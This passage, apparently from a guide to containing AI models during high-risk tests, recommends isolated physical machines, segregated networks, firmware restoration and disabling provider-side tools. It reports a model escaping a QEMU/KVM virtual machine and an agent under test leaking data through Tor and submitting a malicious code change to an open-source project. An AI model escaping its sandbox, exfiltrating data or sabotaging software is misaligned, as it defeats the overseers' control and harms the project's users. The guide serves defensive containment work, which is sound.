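That advice now looks too weak for the most capable models. Proxmox's virtual machines run on QEMU and KVM, and GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from that combination in August 2026. The Trail of Bits trial gave the model unusual advantages, but an operator with anything valuable on the host shouldn't rely on a model lacking them. METR's strict level uses gVisor or a microVM, which exposes less code than a general virtual machine. METR also recommends that a person approve the model's actions during high-risk tests.

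A test in which the model might escape needs at least a virtual machine on a separate physical machine that holds no credentials and no other work. If the model escapes the virtual machine, it controls a computer with nothing worth taking. The operator installs the necessary packages in advance, connects the machine to an isolated network and sends its logs elsewhere. After the test, the operator erases the machine and reinstalls everything. If the model had full control, the operator should also restore the firmware, because the model could have changed it and erasing the disk would not undo that.

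A disposable machine is practical only for long tests. A 20-minute rebuild adds less than 3% to a 12-hour test, but repeating it after each of 10,000 short runs would take 139 days. A rented virtual machine is quicker to replace, but an escape from it would reach the provider's host and perhaps other customers. Renting a whole server avoids that.

The operator has to secure the network as carefully as the machine. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent under test had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. The operator also has to check for tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search, because rules on the test machine don't restrict them. METR advises treating these tools as network access and turning them off for high-risk tests.

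A weaker model that can use only published exploits may not need a separate machine. A patched host with a microVM or gVisor is probably enough, as long as the host has no other users. If the test needs a GPU, that is a reason to keep the separate machine, because the code can then run there in an ordinary container without putting anything else at risk.
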